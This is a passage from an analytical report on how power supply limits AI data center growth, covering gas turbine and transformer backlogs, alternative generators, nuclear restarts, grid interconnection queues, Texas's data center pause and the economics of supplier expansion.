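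Mitsubishi has a backlog of 35 gigawatts of large gas turbines (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). The company will spend over 100 billion yen, or about $635 million, to double its production capacity, according to ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026). That is just over 1% of the cost of one gigawatt of AI capacity. Turbine makers could afford to expand faster, but past gluts have made them cautious.

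New suppliers may shorten the queues for gas turbines a little. The Italian maker Ansaldo Energia, for example, is returning to the American market (Sonal Patel, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, 2026). But customers ordered 38 gigawatts of turbines in a single quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier (*Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy*, 2026), so Wood Mackenzie's February forecast that lead times would start to fall by 2027 now looks optimistic.

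AI companies are a small part of the turbine market, which gives them room to outbid others. Data centers account for less than 10% of Siemens Energy's order backlog, though the true share is probably higher because a utility that buys a turbine to serve a data center may not count as a data center customer. Siemens Energy says data center customers pay especially high prices for fast delivery. But most delivery slots before 2029 are already taken, so an AI company in a hurry has to buy a slot from its holder or use a different kind of generator.

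### Smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells

Buyers have already begun to order smaller turbines. EPRI counted orders for 846 gas turbines totaling 100.3 gigawatts in 2025, up from 399 turbines totaling 58.2 gigawatts in 2024. The average turbine ordered therefore shrank from 146 megawatts to 119.

Some small turbines are aircraft engines adapted to drive a generator. They produce roughly 30 to 50 megawatts each, arrive on trailers and can start within minutes. In March EPRI put the wait for smaller turbines at 18 to 36 months, but in September the chairman of Kawasaki Heavy Industries said his company had a backlog of about five years for small and medium-sized turbines. Waits at other makers may differ. Small turbines need blades similar to those in large ones, so foundries limit their supply too.

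Crusoe, which builds data centers for AI companies, has ordered 29 turbines of a new design from the aircraft developer Boom Supersonic, with first deliveries planned for 2027. They would supply 1.21 gigawatts for about $1.25 billion, or roughly $1,000 per kilowatt for the machines alone. Boom had never sold a power turbine, so its delivery dates are less certain than an established maker's.

Piston engines, which resemble the engines in ships and trucks, avoid the blade shortage because they are made with ordinary castings. In January 2026 a developer ordered 2 gigawatts of gas engines from Caterpillar for the Monarch campus in West Virginia. Deliveries are scheduled from September 2026 to August 2027, so the whole order would arrive within about 19 months. If each engine produces 2.5 megawatts, the site would need to maintain 800 of them, plus spares.

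Using many small units also makes a site more reliable. A one-gigawatt site with 400-megawatt turbines loses 40% of its power when one fails, so it would need an entire spare turbine to keep running at full output. With 40-megawatt turbines, it could cover the loss of one with 4% extra capacity. For a data center without a grid connection, needing less spare capacity offsets part of the higher cost of small units.

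Fuel cells turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit very little of the pollution that makes air permits difficult to get. Bloom Energy, the largest American maker, installed a system for Oracle in 55 days in 2025. It planned to double its manufacturing capacity to 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026, which is a small fraction of the turbine market. The systems are expensive to buy, and their cells need replacing after several years.

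All these gas generators except fuel cells burn more fuel per megawatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, a small turbine that is 38% efficient uses $36 of gas per megawatt-hour, while a combined-cycle plant that is 60% efficient uses $23. For one gigawatt running all year, the difference is about $115 million. If the $50 billion of equipment behind a gigawatt of AI capacity lasts five years, each year of use is worth roughly $10 billion, so the extra fuel costs far less than a year's delay. S&P Global quotes a Siemens Energy executive saying that speed is "currently more critical than efficiency".

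### Solar power with batteries

Solar panels and batteries contain no turbine blades and are made in different factories from gas turbines, so they add to the generating capacity the gas industry can supply. Crews can usually build a large solar farm in one to two years once they have the land and permits.

A solar panel in a sunny American location produces about 25% of its rated output on average, so supplying a data center with one gigawatt of steady power takes at least 4 gigawatts of panels. Battery losses and short winter days raise that to perhaps 5. Sixteen hours of storage, to keep the data center running at night, takes 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At assumed prices of $1.10 per watt for solar and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the panels and batteries would cost about $9 billion, three times as much as a one-gigawatt gas plant at $3,000 per kilowatt. The panels would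 cover roughly 120 square kilometers.

The site would still need backup for several cloudy days in a row. Gas engines can provide this, and they would burn little fuel and emit little pollution because they would run for only a small part of the year. Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, built a small version of such a site for Crusoe in Nevada in four months in 2025. Its used car batteries store 63 megawatt-hours and deliver up to 12 megawatts, about a hundredth of what a gigawatt site needs. For a full-sized version, finding enough land near a good data center site is probably a bigger obstacle than cost.

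### Nuclear power

Reopening a closed reactor is the fastest way to get more nuclear power, but the United States has very few that are fit to run again. In September 2024, Constellation agreed with Microsoft to restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It first aimed for 2028, then moved the date up to 2027. Owners are also restoring Palisades in Michigan and planning to restore Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together the three would supply about 2.2 gigawatts.

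New large nuclear reactors take much longer. Construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began in 2013, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Together they cost around $35 billion, or nearly $16,000 per kilowatt for 2.2 gigawatts of capacity. Chinese companies often finish a reactor in five or six years. Vogtle took about ten in large part because the design was new, the crews were inexperienced and the American supply chain was inadequate. Still, an American company that ordered a reactor today would be unlikely to have it running before the mid-2030s.

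Small modular reactors should eventually be quicker to build, since factories can make a larger share of each one. The first in a Western country will probably be at Darlington in Ontario, where the owner received a construction license in April 2025 and plans to have the first of four 300-megawatt units running by 2030. The budget for all four is 20.9 billion Canadian dollars, or about 12,500 US dollars per kilowatt. Even if the project finishes on time, most other buyers will wait to see how it performs, so small reactors can add little AI capacity before 2030.

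| Source | Time from order or decision to power | Supply | Cost | Permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | 6–7 years for a new order | About 100 GW of turbines ordered in 2025, all sizes | $2,000–3,000 per kW | Major air permit, often a pipeline certificate |
| Smaller turbines | 1.5–3 years, up to 5 at some makers | Growing, limited by blades | About $1,000 per kW for one new model, plus installation and more fuel | Air permit |
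| Piston engines | 1–2 years | 2 GW in one order | More maintenance and fuel | Air permit |
| Fuel cells | Months for a small site | About 2 GW a year from Bloom | High purchase price, replacement cells | Usually a simpler air permit |
| Solar with batteries | 1–2 years | Tens of GW a year in the US | About $9,000 per kW of steady power | Land use |
| Reopened reactors | About 3 years | 2.2 GW in total in the US | Far below that of a new reactor | Nuclear regulator |
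| New large reactors | About 10 years in the US | None under way at large scale | Nearly $16,000 per kW | Nuclear regulator, long review |
| Small modular reactors | About 5 years after the license | 0.3 GW by 2030 at Darlington | About $12,500 per kW | Nuclear regulator, new designs |

### The dispute over turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, about four months after starting work on it. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In early 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, photographed 35 of them from the air. Together they could produce about 420 megawatts, and xAI had no air permit for any of them.

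The dispute was about whether the turbines needed a permit. xAI and the county health department treated them as temporary equipment, which they said could run for up to 364 days without one. The law center argued that the turbines together formed a major source of pollution, and that xAI should have obtained a permit and installed the best available controls before running them. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, in a city that already has bad air.

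A site's size affects which permit it needs because federal law generally sets the threshold for a major source at 250 tons a year for turbines without a steam cycle. A turbine whose exhaust contains 9 parts per million of nitrogen oxides emits about 130 tons of them a year per 100 megawatts, so a site can have around 190 megawatts before it crosses the threshold. A catalyst that cuts the concentration to 2.5 parts per million raises that to almost 700 megawatts. Developers can therefore often get a simpler permit by installing better controls, though local limits and limits on other pollutants may also apply.

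The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived. The law center and the civil rights group NAACP challenged it. In January 2026 the EPA rejected the idea that turbines on trailers are exempt from permits as mobile engines, which makes it harder for other companies to run turbines without a permit. By then xAI had been training models for well over a year. The approach worked for the company, but the people living nearby suffered the consequences, and a court could stop the next company that tries it.

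Complaints about on-site power also come from within the industry. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, questioned whether it is sensible to generate electricity in ways that cause noise and pollution, according to dpa's *Extremer Gewinnsprung bei Siemens Energy* (2026). It isn't clear which installations he meant, and his company sells the larger machines that would replace many of them. Still, local opposition is likely to grow as sites get bigger, and it could slow permits even where equipment is available.

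### Is power the binding limit?

People who think power plant lead times limit the growth of AI computing can point to suppliers' order books. Cavada says the bottleneck is the supply chain's capacity, not demand or capital. Microsoft's complaint that it lacked powered buildings suggests that the shortage had already begun to delay computing.

Planned power plant construction in the United States also looks barely sufficient for AI's growth. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported early in 2026 that developers planned to add a record 86 gigawatts of generating and storage capacity during the year. Of this, 43 gigawatts were solar, 24 were batteries, 12 were wind and only 6 were gas. Batteries generate no power, and solar and wind farms average well below their rated output. At typical rates, the new plants together would produce about 20 gigawatts on average, roughly what Dylan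 Patel expects AI data centers in the United States to add that year. The new plants also have to supply other customers and replace plants that close.

Epoch AI argues instead that AI companies can get the power they need if they are willing to pay more for it. Its main reason is that a gas plant at $3,000 per kilowatt adds about 6% to the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity, while solar with batteries adds about 18%. Few AI companies would cancel a data center over that 12-point difference. Dylan Patel likewise expects EUV machines, not power, to become the main limit.

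This second view seems closer to the truth for the next few years, at least for the industry as a whole, if not for every site. A large turbine ordered in 2026 would arrive too late for a data center that opens in 2028, but engines, small turbines, fuel cells and solar farms can be ready in time, and they come from several supply chains. The argument weakens as demand grows. If AI companies wanted 50 gigawatts of small generators a year, they would soon face a queue like the one for large turbines, and Kawasaki's backlog suggests that this queue has begun to form.

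On-site generation may also be temporary. Mitsubishi Heavy's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, expects the cost of staying off the grid to push data centers back to utilities (Penrod, 2026, *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*). He has an interest in saying so, because utilities buy his company's largest turbines. A data center that starts on its own engines can keep them as backup after it joins the grid.

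### Capacity additions in China and the United States

China adds far more generating capacity than the United States. China's National Energy Administration reported that total capacity rose from 3.35 terawatts at the end of 2024 to 3.89 terawatts at the end of 2025, an increase of about 540 gigawatts. About 315 gigawatts of the new capacity were solar and 120 were wind. The EIA counted 53 gigawatts of additions in the United States in 2025, of which about 15 were batteries. China reports batteries separately, so the comparable American figure is about 38 gigawatts, and China added about 14 times as much.

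That ratio exaggerates the difference in electricity generated. Chinese solar farms produce only about 14% of their rated output on average, because many are in cloudy regions or can't deliver all their power to the grid. The 315 gigawatts China added in 2025 would therefore generate about 44 gigawatts. The 27 gigawatts of solar that American developers added that year would generate about 7 gigawatts, so the gap for solar is about six to one instead of twelve to one.

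China also has much more demand to meet. Its electricity use grew by 5% in 2025, or about 500 terawatt-hours, an average of 56 gigawatts. That increase is several times what Patel expects American AI data centers to add in 2026. Chinese AI companies would need little of this electricity, since export controls on chips and EUV machines limit their computing more than electricity does.

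## Connecting data centers and power plants to the grid

A typical American power plant that opened in 2025 had applied for its grid connection about five years earlier. In 2005 the typical wait was 20 months, according to Advanced Energy United's *Interconnection Progress Report* (2026). Large data centers go through a similar process and can wait just as long. Better rules can shorten the time spent on studies and contracts, but the rest of the wait is for transformers, substations and power lines to be manufactured and built.

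### How a power plant gets a connection

To connect to the grid, a developer applies to the organization that runs the regional transmission network. In all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, that organization is PJM, a company. *Queued Up* (Seel, 2025) traces the basic process to 2003, when the grid had fewer, larger power plants.

Engineers first run a power-flow study, which calculates how much of the plant's output would travel along each line. Electricity spreads over every available path, with less flowing along paths of higher impedance (the opposition to alternating current). Suppose a 900-megawatt plant can reach a city by two routes, and the northern one has twice the impedance of the southern one. The northern route then carries 300 megawatts and the southern one 600. If the northern route has room for only 200, the plant overloads it, even if the southern route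 has room to spare. The engineers repeat the calculation with each important line out of service, because the grid has to keep working after the loss of any one of them. In this example, losing the southern route would send all 900 megawatts along the northern one.

A stability study then simulates the seconds after a fault, such as a lightning strike, to check that generators stay synchronized and that large users don't all switch off together. In July 2024, a faulty line in northern Virginia made data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts switch to backup power almost at once, which left the grid with too much generation. After another incident in July 2026, PJM proposed rules that would make large computing sites stay connected through such disturbances, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

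If the studies show an overload, the operator works out which upgrades would fix it and divides their cost among the projects that cause the overload. Developers who find their share too high withdraw their projects. The others sign an interconnection agreement, and the transmission company starts to build the upgrades.

### How one withdrawal delays the others

When a project withdraws, the results change for every project that remains. In an invented example, four 250-megawatt plants want to use a line with room for another 600 megawatts, and a second line would cost $200 million.

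| Study | Projects left | Total output | Upgrade needed | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 1,000 MW | Second line | $50 million |
| 2 | A, B, C | 750 MW | Second line | $67 million |
| 3 | A, B | 500 MW | None | $0 |

When D leaves, the other three still need the second line, so each has to pay a third more. That is too much for C, which also leaves, and the existing line has enough room for A and B. If each study takes five months, A and B get their answer after three studies, or 15 months, instead of the five months it would have taken if C and D had never applied.

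In PJM's first group of projects under a reformed process, withdrawals cut the number from 306 in the first round of studies to 216 in the second and 130 in the third, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The rounds took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, or 15 months altogether. As can happen with turbine orders, the projects waited longer for the work to start than the work took. All of them had applied by September 2021, but PJM did not begin the first round until January 2024.

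### Study time and construction time

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes an annual count of requests to connect to the grid, called *Queued Up*. The American Public Power Association reports that power plants and batteries totaling 2,061 gigawatts were seeking a connection at the end of 2025. That is more than the existing capacity of the United States, but developers will build only a fraction of it. Of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025 and 75% had withdrawn. More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing an agreement.

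The median project that signed an agreement in 2025 had applied well over three years earlier. For projects that began operating, the median time since application was more than five years. The two figures cover different projects, but they suggest that roughly two years pass between agreement and operation. Halving the time to agreement would therefore reduce a five-year wait to about three and a half years. The gain would be smaller for a developer who needed the three years before the agreement anyway to get permits or turbines.

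The queue has shrunk from a peak of nearly 2,600 gigawatts in 2023, but this is weak evidence that connecting has become easier. Developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts of projects in 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) attributes the rush of withdrawals late that year partly to changes in federal tax law and partly to large groups of projects having to commit or leave. Requests from gas plants rose by 86%, to 253 gigawatts. That is more than GE Vernova and Siemens Energy's combined orders and reservations worldwide, so many of these plants will have to wait for turbines even if they get a connection.

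Texas connects power plants faster than other regions, probably because it requires fewer grid upgrades before they start operating, according to pv magazine USA's *ERCOT outperformed on interconnection in 2024 likely due to connect and manage* (2026). Under "connect and manage", the grid operator makes only the local upgrades a plant needs, then cuts the plant's output whenever lines farther away are full, so the plant can't always sell all its electricity.

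Developers can also take over an existing grid connection. All three American reactor restarts have used transferred connection rights in some form, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026). Duane Arnold is using a solar plant's rights, and the reactor at Three Mile Island is using those of a plant that burns gas and oil. Like Micron's purchase of a finished factory, this saves years, but the number of existing connections is limited.

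### How a large user gets a connection

A data center usually applies to its local utility for a connection, and the utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load. The regional grid operator may also have to study the effect on the wider network. The durations below are rough, typical figures for the United States.

| Step | Rough duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
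| Load study | 6–24 months | Calculations, and earlier requests |
| Contract and deposits | 3–6 months | Negotiation |
| Substation | 2–4 years | Delivery of transformers and breakers |
| Upgrade of an existing line | 1–3 years | Construction, while keeping the grid running |
| New long line | 10 years or more | Permits, landowners, lawsuits |

Suppose the study and contract take 18 months and the substation takes another 36, including 30 spent waiting for transformers. The data center gets power in month 54. If the utility finishes the study and contract in half the time, power arrives in month 45. If the company instead orders the transformers on the day it applies for a connection, they arrive in month 30 and power in month 36. The risk of ordering early is that the study calls for different transformers or that the utility can't connect the site at all.

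Grid upgrades cost little compared with the computers they serve. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that about 10 gigawatts of growth in the Virginia utility Dominion's area had led to some $12 billion of transmission investment, according to the commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). That is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt, a little over 2% of the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity. AI companies could easily pay this, but other customers may end up sharing the bill, and much of the dispute over new rules is about preventing that.

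No one publishes comparable waiting times for large users, so the table mixes utilities' estimates with other signs of delay.

| Place | Wait |
|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | Up to seven years for sites above 100 MW, by Dominion's estimate in 2024 |
| Central Ohio | No new data center agreements from March 2023 to July 2025 |
| Santa Clara, California | Two finished data centers stood empty in late 2025, with grid upgrades due in 2028 |
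| Texas | Results of the first group study due after April 2027, construction later |
| West London | Up to 2035 for some new connections, by a 2022 estimate |
| Dublin | A freeze that the grid operator expected to last until about 2028 |

Ireland had strong reasons for its freeze on data center connections, since data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. In December 2025 its regulator adopted a policy that lets them connect if they provide generation or storage, on-site or nearby, to match their demand. In Britain, large users' requests for grid connections rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. The country's peak demand is only about 45 gigawatts, so most of those projects can't be serious.

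### Speculative requests and the pause in Texas

Texas has the same problem on a larger scale. By December 2025, large users had asked the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for about 226 gigawatts (Wang 2025, *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*). The total reached 438 gigawatts in June 2026 (Walton 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*) and 474 gigawatts in August. About 90% of it was for data centers. The state's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts.

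A company that needs one gigawatt can request a connection in five places and build wherever it gets one first, so planners count five gigawatts of demand. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes many of the requests to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, as "phantom" loads of this kind. Landowners also have a reason to apply, because a site with a promised connection is worth more. In June, Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas utility commission, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

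In July 2025, Ohio regulators ruled that new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. If Texas's queue of requests shrank by the same proportion, about 205 gigawatts would remain, more than twice the state's record demand, though many of those projects would fail for other reasons.

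Texas has begun to filter its queue of grid connection requests. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law covering electricity users of 75 megawatts or more, requires them to disclose duplicate requests in the state, prove they control their site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept being cut off in an emergency. In June 2026 the state's utility commission approved a plan to study projects in groups, starting with "Batch Zero". Projects submitted for that batch total about 205 gigawatts, according to Bracewell (2026).

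On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott halted new data center connections until ERCOT had audited the projects' use of power, water and public money. On September 21, he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for them. He lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised her own moratorium until legislators pass stricter laws. The environmental agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, as Scripps News reports in *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, and SpaceX appears to have received the first permit. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10. By December 3, 95% of the projects had replied, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

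The pause has delayed far less computing than the size of the queue suggests. When it began, only 17 large users, mostly data centers, had passed every check except the final approval, according to Utility Dive (2026). They would draw 6.6 gigawatts after building up for about five years. For most of the others, the pause adds some months to a wait of years. ERCOT has said it will miss the April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero results, but not by how much.

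Political risk may matter more than the lost months. Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, and a long moratorium in Texas would close off a place developers go to avoid delays elsewhere. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

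### Transformers and breakers

A one-gigawatt data center needs several large transformers to lower the voltage of the power it receives. Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025, and at 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. In 2021 buyers waited about a year. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that the largest transformers could take up to four years.

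Manufacturers design most large transformers for a particular site. Workers stack the core from thin sheets of a special magnetic steel and wind copper conductors around it, partly by hand. They dry the paper insulation in a vacuum oven because moisture weakens it. They then fill the tank with oil and test the transformer above its normal voltage. If it fails the test, they may have to take it apart. The finished machine can weigh several hundred tons and may need a special railcar.

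Building a large transformer takes months. The wait for one is two and a half times as long as it was in 2021, but production has not slowed that much, so most of the added wait must be backlog. Clearing it depends on new factories, trained winders and more of the magnetic steel used in transformer cores, which only one American company makes. Hitachi Energy announced a large transformer factory in Virginia in September 2025 and plans to open it in 2028, about three years later.

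Buyers have also had to wait two to three years or more for the highest-voltage circuit breakers, which cut off the current after a fault. Many circuit breakers contain sulfur hexafluoride, a very strong greenhouse gas. The European Union is banning it from new equipment in stages, so manufacturers have to redesign their products while demand is growing.

### Fifteen years of permits for one line

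Where existing lines are full, the grid may need a new one. Permitting has taken up nearly all of the history of SunZia, a 550-mile line that can carry 3 gigawatts of wind power from New Mexico to Arizona.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2008 | The developer applies to cross federal land |
| May 2009 | The federal environmental review begins |
| June 2013 | The government publishes its final environmental statement |
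| January 2015 | The government approves the route |
| February 2016 | Arizona's regulator approves the line |
| 2018 | New Mexico's regulator turns it down |
| June 2021 | A second federal review begins, for a changed route |
| 2022 | New Mexico approves the line |
| May 2023 | The government approves the changed route |
| September 2023 | Construction starts |
| 2026 | Planned start of operation |

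The developer spent 15 years getting permission and planned about three years of construction. Permission took so long partly because many parties could object. The military was worried about a missile range near the original route, and Native American tribes sued in 2024 to protect a valley in Arizona. China built a line of about 1,400 miles from Hami to Chongqing in under two years, between August 2023 and June 2025, so construction is not what makes American lines slow.

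Most data centers don't need a long new transmission line like SunZia. Developers can build near a strong part of the grid, though fewer good sites are left. Utilities can also put higher-capacity wires on existing towers, which usually avoids a dispute over the route.

### What new rules have changed

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, tried to fix the queue for power plants with Order 2023. The order requires grid operators to study requests in groups and give priority to projects that are ready, instead of studying requests one by one in the order they arrived. Developers must show that they control their site, pay larger deposits and face penalties for withdrawing late. Grid operators face fines for late studies. In the example above, C and D would probably have left before the first study.

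The order took effect in most regions in 2024, and Berkeley Lab considers it too early to judge its effect. Grid operators in California, Texas, the Midwest and the central plains each signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025. But ERCOT, the Texas operator, is largely outside FERC's authority, so the order can't fully explain these records. A FERC official said in October 2026 that a power plant can now get through the process in 375 days at best and in roughly two years or more at worst. These times are well below the 2025 median, which still includes many requests from the old system.

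Some grid operators have added fast tracks for large power plants. PJM accepts up to ten requests a year for plants that can be running within three years, and asks for deposits of $500,000 plus $15,000 per megawatt, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). It opened the track in July 2026 and aims to sign an agreement within ten months, according to The Electricity Forum's *PJM Opens Fast Track for Large Generation to Ease Transmission Bottlenecks*. A developer who orders a large turbine today would receive it too late to qualify, so the track mostly helps developers who already have one.

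FERC turned to large users more recently. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers that share a connection with a power plant. In January 2026 it approved a separate study process for large users on the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) grid in the central plains. SPP also got approval for a quicker process for power plants that serve only a large user no more than two substations away. Such a plant affects less of the network, so engineers have less to study.

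In June 2026 FERC told six grid operators to justify their rules for large electricity users or propose better ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. All six operators have now filed proposals, which differ by region on costs, curtailment and whether users must bring their own power supply (Holland & Knight, *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders*, 2026).

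PJM's proposal would study power plants and large users together in one 12-month cycle, instead of separately over about two years. It would replace three full impact studies with a screening period and a single study. But the new process won't open until late 2027, and the first projects won't finish it until 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026). Construction would follow, so the plan can do very little for AI capacity this decade. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM that combining the studies might cause longer delays, as The Business Times reports in *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. This could happen because a larger group has more projects whose withdrawal could change the results for the others.

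### Connecting sooner by accepting curtailment

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand peaks. A data center that agrees to use less power in those hours could connect before all the grid upgrades are ready. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in February 2025 how much new demand American grids could serve this way.

The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. To each area it added a new load that was constant except when it had to cut back to keep total demand from exceeding the area's past seasonal peak.

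| Electricity the new users give up | New demand served | Hours a year with some curtailment | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A data center that gives up 0.25% of its maximum annual electricity use loses the equivalent of 22 hours at full power. Spread over 85 hours, the cut averages about a quarter of full power, so most of the computers could keep running. If a gigawatt of AI capacity is worth roughly $10 billion a year, the lost computing costs about $25 million, and connecting a year sooner is worth 400 times as much.

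The estimate is best read as an upper limit. It compares demand with what each area has served before and ignores the power lines inside the area. But a data center connects at one substation, where the nearest line may be full. The estimate also assumes that the plants that met past peaks are still available, although some have closed. The remaining plants would run harder all year, leaving less time for maintenance in spring and autumn. If American AI data centers added 20 gigawatts every year, as Patel expects them to in 2026, they would use up the 76 gigawatts in less than four years, and other new users will want a share.

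Data center owners also have doubts about cutting their power use when the grid is strained, because customers expect service at all hours and a heat wave can strain the grid for several days in a row. They could run backup generators, but air permits often limit how many hours diesel engines can run. Training runs are easier to slow down than customer services. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while keeping the most urgent jobs on schedule. The test shows that the method can work, but not that it works at a gigawatt site, which has thousands of times as many chips.

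Grid operators have begun to offer such connections, on very different terms. SPP has a service that lets large users connect for up to seven years while they wait for upgrades or new power plants. It has also proposed a service that would cut off users' power whenever the local price passes $25 per megawatt-hour. A gigawatt of AI capacity that earns $10 billion a year earns over $1,100 for each megawatt-hour it uses, so few AI companies would accept being switched off at $25, and the proposed service suits cryptocurrency miners better.

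PJM first wanted to impose curtailment on large users that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM's November proposal would instead let users choose curtailment in return for an earlier connection, if they show that they can cut their use within five minutes. A first failure to do so would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it.

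## How far money and urgency shorten construction

Many lead times depend on how much suppliers and buyers are willing to pay or risk. Suppliers can build factories before they have orders for the output, and buyers can pay them to do so. Both became more willing in 2026, but few of the resulting factories will produce much before 2028.

### Why suppliers expand slowly

A factory takes many years to earn back its cost, and a boom can end much sooner. In the late 1990s, American power companies ordered hundreds of gas turbines to sell electricity in newly deregulated markets. Developers added close to 200 gigawatts of gas plants between 2000 and 2005, more than the market needed. Electricity prices fell, buyers cancelled turbine orders, and large developers such as Mirant and NRG went bankrupt in 2003. Demand for turbines fell short again in the 2010s. Siemens estimated in 2017 that the industry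 could build about 400 large turbines a year but would sell only about 110.

Memory makers go through this cycle more often. According to *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026), rising demand sets off a race to expand, and two or three years later there is a glut and prices collapse. This happened after the 2018 boom and again in 2023. Lead times make the glut worse because companies that start fabs during the same shortage finish them at about the same time.

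New output also lowers the price of everything a supplier already sells. Micron forecast revenue of $61.5 billion for the quarter that began in September 2026. At that rate, a 1% price drop would cost it about $2.5 billion a year.

Suppliers tend to build less capacity than their customers ask for, which can also be sensible, because buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need.

The caution looks strange given how much AI companies spend. By Patel's figures, $1.2 billion of EUV machines can print the chips for a $50 billion data center every year, or $500 billion of data centers over ten years. Expanding production would cost more than this comparison suggests, because EUV accounts for only about 28% of the cost of a 3-nanometer wafer and a chipmaker also needs the rest of the fab.

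ASML receives little of that value. According to Patel, the price of an EUV machine is projected to reach $400 million in 2028, up from $150 million, but it has risen no faster than the machine has improved. ASML therefore has little reason to risk building too much capacity.

Memory makers have raised prices steeply, but output has been slow to rise. Micron's revenue rose from $37 billion in fiscal 2025 to $133 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to grow by only a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*.

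### When a deposit changes the decision

Suppose a memory maker can build a fab for $20 billion. The figures in this example are invented, and future profits are in today's money. If demand holds, the fab will earn $32 billion over its life, a net gain of $12 billion. If there is a glut, it will earn $6 billion, a net loss of $14 billion. If the maker thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, it expects to lose $1 billion on average, so it doesn't build, even though there is a 50% chance that its customers will need the fab.

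Now suppose a customer pays a $6 billion deposit, which the maker credits against later deliveries but keeps if the customer cancels. The loss in a glut falls to $8 billion, and the maker can expect to gain $2 billion. A government can have a similar effect by paying part of the cost.

| Arrangement | Result if demand holds | Result in a glut | Chance of lasting demand needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
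| No help | +$12 billion | −$14 billion | 54% |
| No help, and $4 billion lost on existing sales if demand holds | +$8 billion | −$14 billion | 64% |
| $6 billion deposit | +$12 billion | −$8 billion | 40% |
| 35% subsidy | +$19 billion | −$7 billion | 27% |

At even odds, the deposit costs the customer $3 billion on average. That is less than a third of what one gigawatt of AI capacity is worth in a year, so an AI company that expects a shortage should be willing to pay it. The deposit removes the months or years the chipmaker would have spent waiting for more certainty, but it doesn't speed up construction of the fab.

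### What buyers have paid for

Memory makers used to sign "long-term" agreements that lasted 12 months and did not bind the customer. Mehrotra called them handshake deals at an investor conference in August 2026, according to another article by 박. Micron's new contracts mostly run for five years and require customers to pay for the agreed volume even if they don't take it. By June it had signed 16 of them, backed by $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, according to Fortune (2026). S&P Global (2026) put the minimum revenue that Micron could legally enforce at $100 billion.

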